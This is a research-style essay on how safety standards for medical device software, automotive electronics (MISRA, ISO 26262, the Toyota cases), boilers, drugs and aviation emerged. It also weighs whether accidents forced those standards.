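Recall records are the best available evidence on how often device software goes wrong, and the share of recalls due to software has risen. The figures in the table come from Wallace and Kuhn's *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, the FDA's 2002 guidance, and Fu.

| Period | Recalls of all devices | Due to software | Share |
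|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years 1983 to 1991 | 2,792 | 165 | 5.9% |
| 1992 to 1998 | 3,140 | 242 | 7.7% |
| 1999 to 2005 | Not stated | Not stated | 11.3% |

Fu compares the 11.3 per cent with 6 per cent for 1983 to 1997 and concludes that the rate nearly doubled. But Wallace and Kuhn give the total number of recalls only up to 1991 and describe their later data as incomplete. The rise appears steadier from the FDA's figure for 1992 to 1998 than from Fu's comparison.

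Software recalls can increase simply because more devices contain software, even if the software is no worse. Suppose hospitals use 10,000 models of device, 2,500 of which contain software, and 1 in 100 of those is recalled for a software fault. If other faults cause 400 recalls, software accounts for 25 of 425 recalls, or 5.9 per cent. If software of the same quality spreads to 5,000 models and other recalls stay at 400, software accounts for 50 of 450, or 11.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the spread of software could explain the whole increase. Fu cites an estimate that more than half of the devices on the US market involved software by 2006, and Wallace and Kuhn also suggest its rapid spread as an explanation.

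Better reporting also raises the number of recalls. *Medical Device Recalls* (1989), a report by the US government's audit office, the GAO, found no more than 200 recalls a year before 1985 and about 300 or more afterwards. A 1984 rule required manufacturers to report serious problems, so at least part of the increase may have come from the FDA receiving more reports. A recall also shows that somebody found a fault and acted on it, which AECL did not do for most of a year.

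The FDA also studied what caused the recalls. In the explanation of its 1996 rule, it reported that design errors caused over 90 per cent of software-related device failures in fiscal years 1983 to 1991, and that the usual error was a failure to validate the software before production. The percentage is not very informative, because software failures are systematic and almost all of them are therefore design errors by definition. The finding about validation is more useful because it identifies a step that companies were skipping.

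Of the 242 software recalls between 1992 and 1998, 192 (79 per cent) resulted from changes that companies made after first releasing the product. This supports both the FDA's insistence in 1986 that AECL repeat its tests after every change and the attention that IEC 62304 gives to maintenance.

Wallace and Kuhn tried to identify the type of mistake in 342 software recalls from 1983 to 1997. They classed 43 per cent as faulty logic, 24 per cent as faulty calculation and only 4 per cent as faulty requirements. HSE, in its study of industrial control systems, had attributed 44 per cent of incidents to specifications. Much of the difference is probably because Wallace and Kuhn had only short descriptions from the FDA's database, and when they could not tell whether a programmer had made the mistake or the requirements had omitted a case, they usually recorded it as logic. None of the recalls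 involved deaths or serious injuries, so the figures may not apply to fatal accidents.

None of these figures shows whether the rules worked. The share of recalls due to software rose while the FDA was tightening its requirements, but nobody knows how much it would have risen without the tighter rules.

### Leveson's judgement in 2017

Thirty years after the last Therac-25 overdose, Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, reviewed which causes of the accidents the industry had dealt with. Record-keeping had improved most clearly. The Therac-25 had too little memory to log what it did, whereas logs are now common, though engineers often have more data than they can analyse. Most of the other causes remained. Engineers were still replacing hardware protection with software, assuming that reused software was safe, and blaming operators for confusing designs. Radiation overdoses had also continued.

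Leveson considered the FDA's original response to the Therac-25 impressive but its later follow-through weak, with more emphasis on reporting accidents than on preventing them. Committees could take a decade to update a standard, and some manufacturers did no more than the standard required.

Leveson's deeper objection was that nearly all standards for safety-critical software focus on whether the program meets its requirements, while almost all software accidents come from wrong requirements. She based this on 30 years of accident investigations and reports, and the aviation record suggests the same. The Therac-25 fits this pattern less well because both known faults were coding mistakes, as Leveson and Turner had acknowledged in 1993. But the decision to replace the interlocks with software came before any coding, and even a flawless program would only have hidden the danger until some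 other part failed.

Leveson's preferred model was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which began after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963. Its managers accept only evidence that can be verified by observation, measurement or testing, not predicted probabilities. The Navy had been losing a submarine about every three years. At that rate it would have lost 18 more by 2017, but it lost none that the programme covered. Submarine design and operation also changed in many other ways over that period, so the rule on evidence cannot be the only cause. The Navy is also a single customer that can refuse a vessel, whereas the FDA judges thousands of devices from companies of every size.

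## Automotive electronics, 1977 to 2011

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles without government approval before sale, and the regulator mostly acts after defects appear on the road. The industry had no mature standard for safety-related electronics until 2011. That was 34 years after the first microprocessor went into a production car, the same gap as for medical devices. From 2000, carmakers could have followed IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related control systems, but they wanted their own version.

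### From spark timing to the throttle

General Motors used a microprocessor to time the engine's sparks in the Oldsmobile Toronado. *MISAR* (1978), a conference paper on the system, describes the 1977 Toronado as the first production car with a microprocessor. An earlier paper, *A Production Computerized Engine Timing Control System* (1977), gives the 1978 model instead, so the start date is uncertain by about a year. Bad timing could make the engine run roughly or stall, but the driver still worked the throttle and brakes directly.

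Anti-lock brakes gave electronics more control over the car. A locked wheel slides and the driver can no longer steer, so when a wheel locks, the system lowers the brake pressure and raises it again, many times a second. Bosch's *Antilock braking system* dates the first electronically controlled four-wheel version for cars to 1978, when Mercedes-Benz began offering it in the S-Class. American makers had already sold other versions in cars such as the Lincoln Continental Mark III and the Imperial, according to Zwischengas' *The anti-lock braking system and its development over many decades* (2014). A stricter count of the years before safety standards caught up could therefore start a few years before the Toronado.

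In most cars in 1987, a cable ran from the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that controls how much air enters the engine. BMW's 12-cylinder 7 Series, unveiled that year, used a computer and a motor instead. According to PistonHeads, the computer also closed the throttle at 155 mph, even if the driver wanted to go faster. Such systems were expensive and spread slowly. Toyota did not fit one to the Camry until the 2002 model year.

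Electronics could first override the driver in 1978, with the arrival of anti-lock brakes, which can release a wheel while the driver is still pressing the pedal. Counting from 1978 instead of 1977 shortens the delay by only a year. There is also a case for counting from 1987, when the electronic throttle arrived, which shortens the delay by ten years. A faulty anti-lock system can switch itself off and leave ordinary brakes, but a car with an electronic throttle has no cable to fall back on.

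### From MISRA to ISO 26262

The first guidance came from Britain. The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) began in the early 1990s as a project in SafeIT, a government research programme, and published *Development guidelines for vehicle based software* in November 1994, according to MISRA. The guidelines had four integrity levels, based on how well a driver could control the car after a failure. The group meant them to last about ten years and fill the gap until IEC 61508 appeared, according to the company Phaedrus Systems.

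Under the 1994 guidelines, developers were supposed to use only a restricted part of a programming language. Carmakers were then moving to C, a language in which it is easy to write valid code that does the wrong thing. A programmer who means to check whether the speed is zero, but types one equals sign instead of two, sets the speed to zero. Two MISRA members were separately writing C rules for their suppliers and decided to combine them. Seven people from five companies wrote the combined rules, called MISRA C, and another 35 reviewed them before publication in April 1998 (MISRA, 2023). MISRA C covers only coding, so a program that follows every rule can still open the throttle at the wrong moment.

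Work on a full standard started in Germany. Its carmakers took notice when IEC 61508 became a German standard in 2001, writes Ross (2016), in *Functional Safety for Road Vehicles*. Ross belonged to the German group of carmakers and suppliers that outlined the new standard in 2004 and then worked out many of its details with French colleagues. A committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first met in Berlin from 31 October to 2 November 2005. (The book prints 2015, which must be a mistake, because ISO published the standard, ISO 26262, in November 2011.)

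| End of the delay | From first microprocessor, 1977 | From anti-lock brakes, 1978 | From electronic throttle, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISRA guidelines, 1994 | 17 years | 16 years | 7 years |
| MISRA C, 1998 | 21 years | 20 years | 11 years |
| ISO 26262, 2011 | 34 years | 33 years | 24 years |
| ISO 26262, second edition, 2018 | 41 years | 40 years | 31 years |

The delay to first guidance was therefore 17 years, and the delay to maturity was 34. ISO 26262 covers a vehicle's whole life, grades its demands by possible harm, and lists the documents a developer must produce, which an assessor can check. It is less certain how widely the standard was accepted in 2011. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the final draft shortly before publication. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, the committee's report, says that many companies intended to follow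 the standard, but that nobody knew whether all of them would. The first edition also applied only to passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. The second edition added trucks, buses and motorcycles in 2018, which is therefore the better date for road vehicles as a whole.

The year 1994 is too early to count as the point when safety standards matured, because carmakers could ignore the guidelines published that year. Toyota, for example, did not claim to have followed them, according to *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (Koopman, 2014), a lecture by an engineer who had testified against the company.

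### Why carmakers wanted their own version

IEC 61508 suited chemical plants, where engineers install a system on one site and can test it there before the plant starts. A carmaker builds the same design hundreds of thousands of times, so it has to establish that the design is safe before production begins. ISO 26262 therefore requires managers to confirm this before they release the design to the factory. It also covers manufacture and repair.

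Mass production also makes faults that are rare in a single car frequent across all the cars built. Koopman estimates that a chip in a car has a dangerous random fault about 0.2 times per million hours. At that rate, a single controller running day and night would have one about every 570 years. But Toyota built around 430,000 Camrys a year. If each runs for an hour a day, one year's production runs for about 157 million hours annually and has about 31 dangerous faults, or one every twelve days, although the cars' protective features should catch some of them.

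Suppliers make most of a car's electronics, and they keep their designs secret from competitors and, as far as they can, from the carmaker. Neither supplier nor carmaker can then judge the whole system, because a throttle supplier does not know how the brakes will behave and the carmaker may never see the throttle's code. ISO 26262 requires the two companies to agree in writing on who will do each safety task and what evidence each will give the other.

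A car also has a driver who can brake, steer or switch off the engine when something goes wrong. MISRA had already based its integrity levels on this, and ISO 26262 made it one of the three things that engineers rate for every hazard. (Developers of automated vehicles later needed other standards, since they could not rely on a driver.)

### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard

Engineers list the ways a function could go wrong and the situations in which this might happen, then rate each combination for severity, exposure and controllability.

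| Rating | Severity: the likely harm | Exposure: how common the situation is | Controllability: who could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost inconceivable | Drivers in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of drivers |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% of drivers |
| 3 | Fatal injuries, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% of driving time | Fewer than 90% of drivers |
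| 4 | Not used | More than 10% of driving time | Not used |

The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (lowest) to D (highest). The standard lists every combination in a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. With a lower total, or a zero on any scale, ordinary quality management is enough.

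Suppose a fault opens the throttle fully on a motorway. A crash at that speed could easily kill, so severity is 3. Many people spend more than a tenth of their driving time on motorways, so exposure is 4. Controllability depends on the brakes, which in many cars draw their power assistance from a partial vacuum created by the engine. Pumping the pedal at full throttle uses up that vacuum. Koopman cites government tests in which drivers then needed an average of 175 pounds of force on the pedal to hold the car, compared with 15 to 44 pounds with assistance. Many drivers could not press that hard, so controllability is 3. The total is 10, or ASIL D.

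A car might have brakes that do not rely on the engine for power and can stop the car at full throttle however often the driver pumps them. If at least 90 per cent of drivers could then stop safely, controllability improves to 2 and the function needs only ASIL C. If at least 99 per cent could, it needs only ASIL B.

Software that closes the throttle whenever the driver brakes would help just as much on the road. But if it is part of the throttle system, it cannot lower the grade, because engineers must rate a function as if it had no protective features of its own. Otherwise a developer could cite a safeguard as a reason not to check that safeguard thoroughly.

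Higher grades have stricter requirements. At ASIL D, dangerous random hardware failures must occur less than once in 100 million hours. At that rate, the Camrys in Koopman's example would have fewer than two such failures a year instead of 31. For software, ISO 26262 strongly recommends the same detailed test coverage that DO-178B requires for the most critical aircraft software.

Controllability is probably the hardest of the three to rate, because it requires predicting how frightened people will react. When Boeing assessed MCAS on the 737 MAX, it similarly misjudged how pilots would respond.

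### The Audi 5000

In the 1980s, many owners of the Audi 5000 reported that their car had suddenly accelerated, often from a standstill, and that the brakes had not stopped it. Volkswagen, the importer, reshaped the accelerator pedal and raised the brake pedal in recalls in 1982 and 1983, but the complaint rate stayed high. A television programme in November 1986 portrayed the car as "out of control", which added to the complaints. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), later calculated 556 complaints per 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with an average of 28 for all cars.

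NHTSA asked a government laboratory, the Transportation Systems Center, to investigate. According to the National Academies, the centre reported in 1988 that it had found no way for the engine and brakes to fail together without leaving physical evidence. It concluded that drivers had pressed the accelerator when they meant to brake. The Audi's pedals and seats were arranged differently from those of comparable American cars, and many of the drivers had not owned their Audis for long.

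Electronics may still have contributed. After the 1983 model year, Audi fitted an electronic device to steady the engine's idling speed, and its faults sometimes made the engine surge. These surges were too weak to explain the complaints, but the investigators suspected that the surges had startled some drivers into pressing the wrong pedal.

The centre then studied ten makes of car for *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (1989), which engineers call the Silver Book. For months, its investigators exposed cruise-control modules to temperature changes, unsteady power and electrical interference, and saw only momentary malfunctions. They also cited tests showing that the brakes would quickly stop a car that accelerated from rest. They again blamed driver error for most cases of sudden acceleration from rest or low speed.

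Later experience supports pedal error as an explanation for sudden acceleration. During the 1980s and 1990s, more manufacturers fitted a lock that makes the driver press the brake before shifting out of park. Reports of sudden acceleration in car parks and driveways then fell substantially. The lock stops a driver from putting the car in gear with a foot on the wrong pedal, but it would not correct a faulty engine computer.

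### Toyota and the NASA study

Between 2003 and 2006, several owners asked NHTSA to investigate sudden acceleration in Toyotas, and some suspected the electronic throttle. NHTSA again blamed drivers for pressing the wrong pedal. In 2007 its analysts noticed a different pattern, in which cars kept accelerating for a long time at high speed. They traced it to loose rubber floor mats that trapped the accelerator pedal, and Toyota recalled the mats.

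On 28 August 2009, a Toyota-made Lexus ES 350 crashed near San Diego at more than 100 mph, killing all four people in it. The driver was an off-duty highway patrol officer who had borrowed the car from a dealer. Investigators found a mat from another model under the accelerator, and damage from long, hard braking. Toyota issued a wider recall that autumn to reshape pedals, and in January 2010 it recalled pedals that stuck. Congress held hearings in February.

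Many people still suspected the electronics, so NHTSA commissioned a study from NASA. Engineers examined the throttle system of the 2005 Camry, including more than 280,000 lines of code, and tested six cars whose owners had complained (NASA, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration*, 2011). Strong electromagnetic interference slowed or stalled some engines but did not make any car accelerate.

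NASA identified two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide without recording a fault. In one, a specific combination of two electrical faults would make the two pedal position sensors send the same signals as if a driver were pressing the accelerator. In one owner's pedal, the engineers found only one of the two faults needed, a "tin whisker" (a hair-like crystal that conducts electricity) joining the outputs of the two sensors. If such pairs of faults were causing accidents, single faults should have been far more common, and the computer would have recorded most of them. But Toyota's warranty records showed fewer repairs for such faults than there were driver reports of sudden acceleration.

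The other possibility was a software mistake that opened the throttle and that the chip monitoring the main processor failed to detect. NASA looked for one and found none. It warned in its report that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur", but concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings. IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* reports that Ray LaHood, the US transport secretary, went further and declared that there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas.

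The complaints were also evidence against an electronic cause. They rose with publicity, but not consistently with Toyota's introduction of electronic throttles. NHTSA investigated 58 Camry crashes and got usable data from the recorders in 52 of the cars. Twelve of those 52 crashes turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. NHTSA attributed one of the other 40 to a floor mat and 39 to pedal mistakes. In 29 of the 39, the recorder showed no braking, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second. The National Academies judged that NHTSA was justified in closing its investigation.

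Toyota's road testing could not have ruled out a defect as a cause of unintended acceleration. NASA put reports of such events at about one per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota had driven test cars about 35 million miles, so even if a defect had caused every reported case, the company would have had only about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing one.

NASA did not examine which standards or processes Toyota had used to manage hazards, but it suggested that NHTSA consider the kinds of controls that the railway, aerospace, military and medical industries used for safety-critical functions.

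### The Bookout verdict

In 2007, a 2005 Toyota Camry driven by Jean Bookout crashed in Oklahoma. Bookout was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Toyota had not recalled that model for floor mats or sticking pedals. On 24 October 2013, a jury found Toyota liable and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and to Schwarz's estate. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Among several hundred similar cases, this was the first in which a jury heard extensive testimony from software experts, according to *Toyota Case* (Yoshida, 2013).

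The plaintiffs' two software experts, Philip Koopman and Michael Barr, criticised both the design and the code. Koopman did not see the code, but Barr's team did. Their main points were:

- Both pedal signals passed through the same part of one chip, so a single fault there could corrupt both.
- The function that set the throttle angle was 1,300 lines long and had a score of 146 on a measure of complexity by which engineers consider anything over 50 untestable.
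- The program had more than 9,000 global variables, which are stored values that any part of a program can change.
- Barr's team counted about 80,000 violations of MISRA C.
- NASA had credited the 2005 car with memory that corrected its own errors, but the car did not have it. NASA had also not analysed the software in the monitoring chip.

In the experts' theory of the crash, a single corrupted bit in memory could stop Task X, the part of the program that set the throttle angle, and leave the throttle at its last setting. The monitoring chip was supposed to detect this, but only when the driver pressed or fully released the brake. A driver who was already braking when the task stopped would have had to release the brake fully to regain control of the engine.

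Toyota answered that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and braked too late. Its expert testified that no realistic fault explained the crash and that the car's protective features would have caught any realistic failure. The software-fault theory also depends on unlucky timing, because if Task X had stopped before Bookout braked, pressing the brake would have triggered the check and closed the throttle in a fraction of a second. Nobody could show that the task had stopped, because a corrupted bit may leave no trace.

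The plaintiffs' lawyer thought the verdict depended partly on the car's skid marks, which Koopman puts at 150 feet. "Toyota just couldn't explain those away," the lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of Toyota. The marks prove that Bookout braked but not what opened the throttle, so they are consistent with either a software fault or a late correction by the driver. Engineers were still arguing about the case four years later. In *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* (2017), a mailing-list discussion of the engineer David Cummings's criticism of the verdict, one participant wrote that Toyota's design was "not defensible in court".

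Barr claimed to have found defects that NASA had missed, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). But showing that a defect could open a throttle does not prove that it did so in a particular crash, and it remains unproven that software caused the Bookout crash. The jury in that case only had to decide what was more likely than not, and it considered one crash, while NHTSA looked at thousands of complaints. Mats, sticking pedals and drivers' mistakes very probably explain most of those complaints.

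Toyota's throttle may well have been safe, but the company had little evidence to convince a sceptical outsider. Koopman notes that NASA's report contains no written safety argument from Toyota and no software process that an outsider could audit. NASA also found the code hard to check with standard tools.

### The standard was already under way

Work on ISO 26262 began before Toyota's recalls, because electronics were making cars more complex. The German group outlined the standard in 2004, three years before the first floor-mat recall, and the ISO committee first met in 2005. ISO circulated a draft in 2009, according to the Volpe Center. The final draft dates from January 2011, the month before NHTSA released NASA's findings. Gradin and Ortman, two students in Sweden, used that draft to develop a system that steers Scania trucks away from collisions. The recalls may have made companies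 more willing to adopt the standard.

### How it spread without an American rule

US vehicle standards specify what a car must do, such as stop within a certain distance, not how its maker must design or test the electronics. ISO 26262 therefore spread mainly through contracts. A carmaker that follows it needs evidence from its suppliers, so it makes that evidence a condition of purchase. A throttle-system maker then needs failure data from its chip supplier. Design & Reuse describes such exchanges all the way from chip designers to carmakers. Carmakers' contracts already listed hundreds of required tests, so carmakers needed no new mechanism to enforce the standard. A supplier with customers in several countries also has good reason to develop one product that meets the strictest customer's requirements.

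Product liability gave carmakers another reason to follow ISO 26262. No law required certification to the standard, but liability law indirectly obliged them to comply (Munir, 2017). The MISRA guidelines were also voluntary, but in the Bookout trial Koopman used them as an example of accepted practice when Toyota designed the throttle. Since 2011, carmakers that ignore ISO 26262 have risked being compared in court with that standard, which is far better known than the MISRA guidelines.

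European governments also check more before a car goes on sale. Under type approval, a manufacturer must have each type of vehicle approved, and a 2007 directive listed more than 50 subjects to cover. The National Academies report that manufacturers had to show, usually to independent auditors, that they had taken steps such as systematically analyzing possible failures. ISO 26262 calls for the same kinds of analysis, so a company that followed it would already have much of this evidence.

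After the NASA study, NHTSA considered rules on brakes that override the throttle, keyless ignition and data recorders. It also sponsored and published a comparison of ISO 26262 with five other safety standards, but did not require carmakers to follow any of the standards.

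## Whether accidents forced the standards

The usual explanation for safety standards is that industries adopt them after disasters. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (Higgins) tells most of aviation's history this way. Investigators worked out why each aircraft crashed, and the industry then added a protection, such as an alarm for pilots who forget to lower the landing gear. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of AI companies, argues that many industries accepted rigorous outside checks only when serious accidents left them little choice.

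An assurance standard is an agreement about evidence. Engineers learn from accidents how to fix machines, but an industry can fix many machines without reaching such an agreement.

### Three tests

If an accident helped cause a standard, the drafting should have begun after the accident, the drafters should have cited it as a reason, and the standard should address what went wrong. None of these tests is conclusive by itself, because a committee may keep quiet about an accident that embarrassed its members, and a requirement may fit an accident by coincidence.

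| Accident | Standard | Did drafting begin afterwards? | Did the drafters cite it? | Does the content answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat explosions up to 1830 | Franklin Institute report, 1836 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grover shoe factory, 1905 | Massachusetts rules, 1907, then ASME code, 1915 | Yes | In ASME's later histories | Yes |
| A320 crash at Habsheim, 1988 | DO-178B, 1992 | Yes, by a few months | No | No |
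| Flixborough, Seveso and Bhopal, 1974 to 1984 | IEC 61508, 2000 | Yes | Bell cited badly run computer projects | In part |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | IEC 61508, 2000 | No | None known | In part |
| Therac-25 overdoses, 1985 to 1987 | FDA design controls, 1996, and IEC 62304, 2006 | Yes | FDA cited recall figures | Yes |
| Audi 5000 complaints, 1980s | MISRA guidelines, 1994 | Yes | None known | No |
| Lexus crash near San Diego, 2009 | ISO 26262, 2011 | No | None known | In part |

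Boilers are a good example of accidents forcing standards, although the link to the mature standard is indirect. The Grover explosion led to state rules, and the prospect of different rules in each state created demand for a single code.

Among software accidents, Therac-25 comes closest to having forced a standard. The strictest class of IEC 62304 requires developers to look for both of the mistakes that caused overdoses. But the standard came 21 years after the first overdose, which is a long time for one event to keep influencing a committee. No software disaster prompted the standards for avionics or cars. The first edition of DO-178 was not a response to a crash, and German carmakers and suppliers had outlined ISO 26262 five years before the Lexus crash.

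Part of the difference is probably that a burst boiler leaves little doubt about what failed. After an accident with a computer, investigators have to decide whether the program, its requirements, the hardware or the operator was at fault, and they often blame the operator. They blamed the crew at Habsheim and the drivers in most of the Audi and Toyota cases. A committee can't easily base a standard on an accident whose cause people still dispute.

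The timing test is also easy to pass where accidents are common. American steamboats had about seven boiler explosions a year from 1816 to 1848. If these came at random, the latest explosion before any given date would have been about seven weeks earlier on average. A steamboat law would therefore usually have come soon after an explosion, whatever date Congress had chosen.

### Starting a standard, speeding it up, or giving it force

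People who say that an accident "led to" a standard may mean that it caused people to start drafting the standard, companies to adopt an existing one sooner, or a legislature to give a regulator more power. An accident can have any of these effects without the others.

Accidents have seldom started the technical work. One exception was the explosion of the *Helen McGregor* in 1830, after which the US Treasury paid for experiments on why boilers burst. The Grover explosion led to a state law, but boiler makers had adopted written specifications 16 years before it.

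Faster adoption is more common. Piper Alpha and Stuxnet both had this effect on standards that committees were already writing.

The clearest evidence is that accidents gave regulators new legal powers. The release at Seveso led to a European directive, and the 737 MAX crashes led to a US law on how the FAA supervises manufacturers. But a regulator can do little with new powers unless it knows what to require. Congress ordered steamboat inspections in 1838 but put no criteria in the act, although the Franklin Institute had published recommendations two years earlier. The inspections had no measurable effect. The act of 1852 did set criteria, and explosions fell. The FDA's reviewers also had no standard to apply when they dealt with the Therac-25 in 1986.

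### The drug disasters of 1937 and 1961

Drug law is the best-known example of disaster leading to regulation. In 1937 the chief chemist of the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, in diethylene glycol so that the company could sell it as a liquid. The company's laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody checked whether the solvent was safe. Diethylene glycol is poisonous, and Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, reports more than 100 deaths in 15 states within two months.

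No law required a safety test. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the medicine an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, although it contained none.

Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. The act was a reaction to the deaths, as Wax (1995) describes it in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, but the bill predated them. By the early 1930s most people concerned agreed that the existing law of 1906 was obsolete, and Ballentine writes that they had settled most of their arguments about a replacement by 1937. The bill had then stalled. The deaths got it moving again and led Congress to add a section requiring companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. A few tests on animals would have shown that the syrup was unsafe.

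Thalidomide is a less clear case because the 1938 law had worked as intended. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave the drug to pregnant women for nausea until 1961. *The Origins of Regulations for Pharmaceutical Products and Medical Devices* (Fraser, Redberg and Melvin, 2025) reports that it caused about 2,000 deaths and birth defects in about 10,000 children. Americans largely escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had found the evidence of safety inadequate and held to that opinion under heavy lobbying.

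Congress changed the law anyway in 1962, by passing a bill that was already pending. Its main new requirement was that manufacturers prove in controlled trials that a drug works. Thalidomide worked quite well as a sedative, but it caused birth defects. Some provisions, such as a duty to disclose side effects, did relate to the scandal, but the disaster mostly helped supporters pass a reform they had wanted for other reasons.

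The thalidomide disaster also seems to have delayed a law on medical devices. President Kennedy had proposed one in 1962, but according to Fraser and colleagues, Congress put devices aside to deal with thalidomide and didn't pass a device law until 1976. In the meantime, a government study group reported in 1970 on 512 deaths from heart valves and 89 from pacemakers. A contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield went on sale in 1971 without any regulator having examined it, and the FDA suspended sales in 1974 after reports of serious infections.

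### The aviation laws of 1926 and 1958

Brundage and colleagues also mention a law that the industry itself wanted, the US Air Commerce Act of 1926, which introduced federal licences for pilots and certificates for aircraft. According to the FAA's *A Brief History of the Federal Aviation Administration*, aviation leaders thought aeroplanes would never reach their commercial potential unless the government raised safety standards. Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, attributes this view to public distrust of the new airlines, which had no liability insurance and hardly any airports or marked routes. In 1925 Congress agreed to pay private companies to carry airmail, which attracted large investors. Downs thinks some kind of federal regulation was inevitable from then on.

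An accident played a part even in the passage of the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Several earlier bills had failed, partly because the industry could not agree on what it wanted. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm, and General Billy Mitchell, who wanted an independent air force, publicly accused the government of criminal neglect. President Coolidge ordered a court martial for Mitchell and asked the banker Dwight Morrow to lead a review of aviation policy. Morrow's board heard 99 witnesses and published its report a little over a month after its first meeting. Board members then introduced bills based on the report, and Coolidge signed the act in May 1926.

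The loss of the *Shenandoah* came at the right time to have forced the standards, but their content fits that explanation poorly, since licensing commercial pilots would not have saved a Navy airship. The loss created a political crisis that the President wanted to end, and the industry already had proposals ready.

The Grand Canyon collision fits the usual story better, although reform had begun before it. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided at 21,000 feet, and all 128 people aboard died. FAA's *Lockheed L-1049 Super Constellation and Douglas DC-7* calls the accident a major factor in the creation of the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958. But earlier in 1956, according to a chronology published by the FAA (2022), a House subcommittee had opened hearings that covered air traffic control and the arrival of commercial jets. President Eisenhower had appointed an adviser that February to plan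 new aviation facilities.

In 1957 Congress asked for a plan for an independent aviation agency by 15 January 1959. In the spring of 1958, two airliners collided with military aircraft within a month of each other. Eisenhower told Congress on 13 June that the proposal had been due early in the next session, but that the second collision, over Maryland, had made it too urgent to wait. The collision therefore brought the plan forward by about seven months. The new agency took sole charge of air traffic control for civil and military aircraft. This addressed the 1958 collisions more directly than the one over the Grand Canyon, where both aircraft were civil.

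### Research on focusing events

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the term "tragedy narrative" for the belief that regulation follows disaster because a dramatic event angers the public and politicians respond with rules. Its main rival is capture theory, which holds that industries obtain the regulation that suits them. The two are hard to separate in practice. The drug act of 1938 seems to fit the tragedy narrative and the aviation act of 1926 capture theory, but both were old proposals that passed soon after an accident.

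Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studied when disasters change policy, uses the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn about at nearly the same time. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on Birkland's book *After Disaster*, the attention such an event gets depends on the deaths and damage it causes, media coverage, the number of groups that speak up, and what those groups think of existing policy.

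Birkland also compared what witnesses told congressional committees about earthquakes and hurricanes. Witnesses discussing a particular earthquake mostly talked about disaster relief, while those discussing earthquakes in general mostly talked about the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses talked about relief in both situations. Earthquakes, unlike hurricanes, seem to have had a group of people who promoted prevention between disasters. This fits one of the conditions Birkland examines in *Lessons of Disaster*, that somebody must already have policy ideas for legislators to draw on.

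The condition explains much about the drug and aviation laws. Boilers illustrate the other part of the theory, that the event's harm has to be concentrated. The American boiler explosions of 1880 killed an average of about 1.5 people each, and no state adopted strong rules for boilers on land for another 27 years. The Grover explosion killed 58 people in one building, and Massachusetts acted within about two years.

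The largest recent study, the book *Policy Shock* (2017), uses ten case studies of offshore oil, nuclear power and finance to trace how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to major crises. The responses ranged from cosmetic changes that disguised inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies.

In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, a talk about the project, Balleisen (2014) says a crisis is more likely to lead to significant change if the government has already put effort into a reform that opponents blocked, if the harm is severe and has obvious villains and victims, and if people think it could happen to them. Several similar crises in a row have more effect than one. Balleisen also notes that the process often takes a decade or more, because finding the causes and writing the policy are both complicated. By that measure, the FDA's design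 controls, which took effect ten years after the last Therac-25 overdose, were not unusually late.

Hutter and Lloyd-Bostock, in *Regulatory crisis*, also distinguish disasters from regulatory crises, which they define as losses of public confidence in the regulator that may or may not follow a disaster. According to Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2018), they found that such crises began at different times after the disasters, and that in some cases the regulator's own response was as much to blame as the disaster. The distinction matters in cases like the 737 MAX, where people lost confidence in the FAA's supervision of Boeing, so Congress changed that supervision and left the software standard alone.

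### The accidents that changed nothing

None of this research shows how often an accident leads to a standard. In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say they chose cases in which regulation usually did change, because they wanted to know how it changed. They also note that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant regulatory change, and that the 1990 US acid rain programme began without a crisis. They quote Carpenter and Sin's complaint that the link between crises and regulation is so widely accepted that hardly anyone has tested it.

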